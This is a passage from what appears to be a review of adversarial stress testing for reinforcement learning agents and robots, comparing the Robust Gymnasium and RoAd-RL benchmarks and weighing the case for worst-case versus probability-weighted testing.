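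The size of the errors was realistic. On flat indoor ground, the robot's estimate of its own orientation was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees, and such errors tend to grow on rough or slippery ground. But real errors aren't chosen together with the commands to make the robot fall. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such failures in use non-negligible without estimating how probable the attack sequence is. Scoring the attack with a probability model, as in adaptive stress testing, would help to estimate that probability.

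### How two benchmarks handle realism

Researchers use benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks and tests, to compare results. Gu and colleagues' Robust Gymnasium offers a wide choice of interference, while *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) applies a narrower test in the same way to every agent.

| | Gu and colleagues | Mohan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | Observations, observed rewards, actions, the robot's body and its surroundings | Observations |
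| Adversaries | Random noise, changed bodies or surroundings, and any adversarial algorithm, including a language model | Three attacks that use the policy network's gradients |
| Tasks | Over 60, including mazes and robot arms with goals | Landing a spacecraft and highway driving |
| Score in the experiments | Mostly reward during training | Return averaged over five budgets, relative to the undisturbed return |
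| Who sets the limits | The tester | The benchmark's authors, with the same five budgets for every task |

Robust Gymnasium's goal-reaching tasks include reaching, pushing, sliding and picking up with a robot arm. It also has a door task in which a second robot arm obstructs the first. Testers can apply the interference at every step, at intervals or once per episode, and they can limit it to the test or include it in training. Interfering with the observed rewards matters only while an agent is learning, because a trained goal-conditioned policy doesn't read its reward.

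In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments, the distance to a door and the height of its handle changed together. An agent designed for such linked changes kept a steadier reward than one trained in alternation with an adversary that falsified its observations. Training against false observations apparently did little to prepare an agent for a plausible change in its surroundings. Gu and colleagues let users set the ranges that determine how realistic each test is, so two groups' results on Robust Gymnasium may not be comparable.

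Mohan and colleagues tested agents trained with three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) on both tasks, covering 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence over 115,200 episodes. Their scores are returns, and a score of 1 means no loss. The SAC agent's score for landing a spacecraft fell to 0.59 under the most damaging attack, and averaging the last three observations raised it to 0.75. On the highway, the attacks alone left the SAC agent's score at about 1.00, but the same averaging cut it to between 0.53 and 0.55. Mohan and colleagues write in their summary that averaging performs strongly throughout, but their highway results contradict this.

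The highway PPO agent scored 1.000 under every attack with every defence, so the test can't distinguish between the defences. It also doesn't establish that the agent is robust, since none of the three attacks plans ahead. The budgets treat positions, speeds and angles alike, so they don't correspond to the errors of any real sensor.

The same ε also sets different limits for different types of agent. For agents with discrete actions, each number in the observation can change by up to ε. For agents with continuous actions, such as SAC, ε limits the combined change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Highway observations contain 25 numbers, so changing each by ε makes a combined change of 5ε. The SAC agent therefore faced a much tighter limit than a discrete agent with the same ε, which may partly explain its high undefended score.

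### Should a tester look for the worst case?

A common argument for worst-case tests is that real opponents adapt. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, the blocker found a new tactic after the runner had learned to resist the old one. In Go, a human learned to beat a superhuman program with an attack that a computer had discovered. Tests that averaged over typical opponents would have missed both weaknesses.

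It makes more sense to give the adversary a plausible attacker's knowledge and channels, and plenty of time to train, than to assume that attackers will be unskilled. Critics can object that few real opponents have a learned adversary's abilities. Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to make a simulated robot fall, using joysticks to push it and change its commands. The robot had a simple controller with no special training against pushes, but only three volunteers succeeded in the five minutes each was given. The quickest averaged 4.0 seconds per fall, compared with 1.38 seconds for a learned adversary that could act at most five times a second and had no access to the robot's joint readings. But five minutes is very little practice, and somebody who finds a working attack can teach it to others.

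The other main argument is that rare events happen when agents are widely used. If a delivery robot fails once in a million trips and a fleet makes 500,000 trips a day, the fleet has a failure every two days on average. This is a good reason to search for rare failures, but not to treat them all as equally important. A sequence with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁵ per trip would occur in that fleet about once in 5 million years. Without a hostile opponent, the tester needs to know how likely each failure is, and importance sampling is better suited to estimating this than a worst-case score.

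The strongest practical objection to preparing for the worst case is that it makes agents too cautious. Venkatesh and colleagues' tracking agent ran out of time in most episodes even when nobody attacked it. Lee and colleagues note that ACAS X could guard against sudden climbs by intervening earlier, but pilots would then receive more unnecessary alerts. Shi and colleagues warn that training against the adversary too often can make a robot overly conservative.

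The loss in ordinary performance can be small, however. Shi and colleagues retrained their controller with the learned adversary in only 5% of cases. Newly trained adversaries then failed to make it fall in simulation or on the real robot, even with false readings of up to 5 degrees. Its average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 metres per second. ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS in large simulations, and gave about half as many alerts. A worst-case test also doesn't make an agent cautious by itself. The tester can report a failure with its estimated likelihood, and the designer can then decide whether preventing it is worth the loss in ordinary performance.
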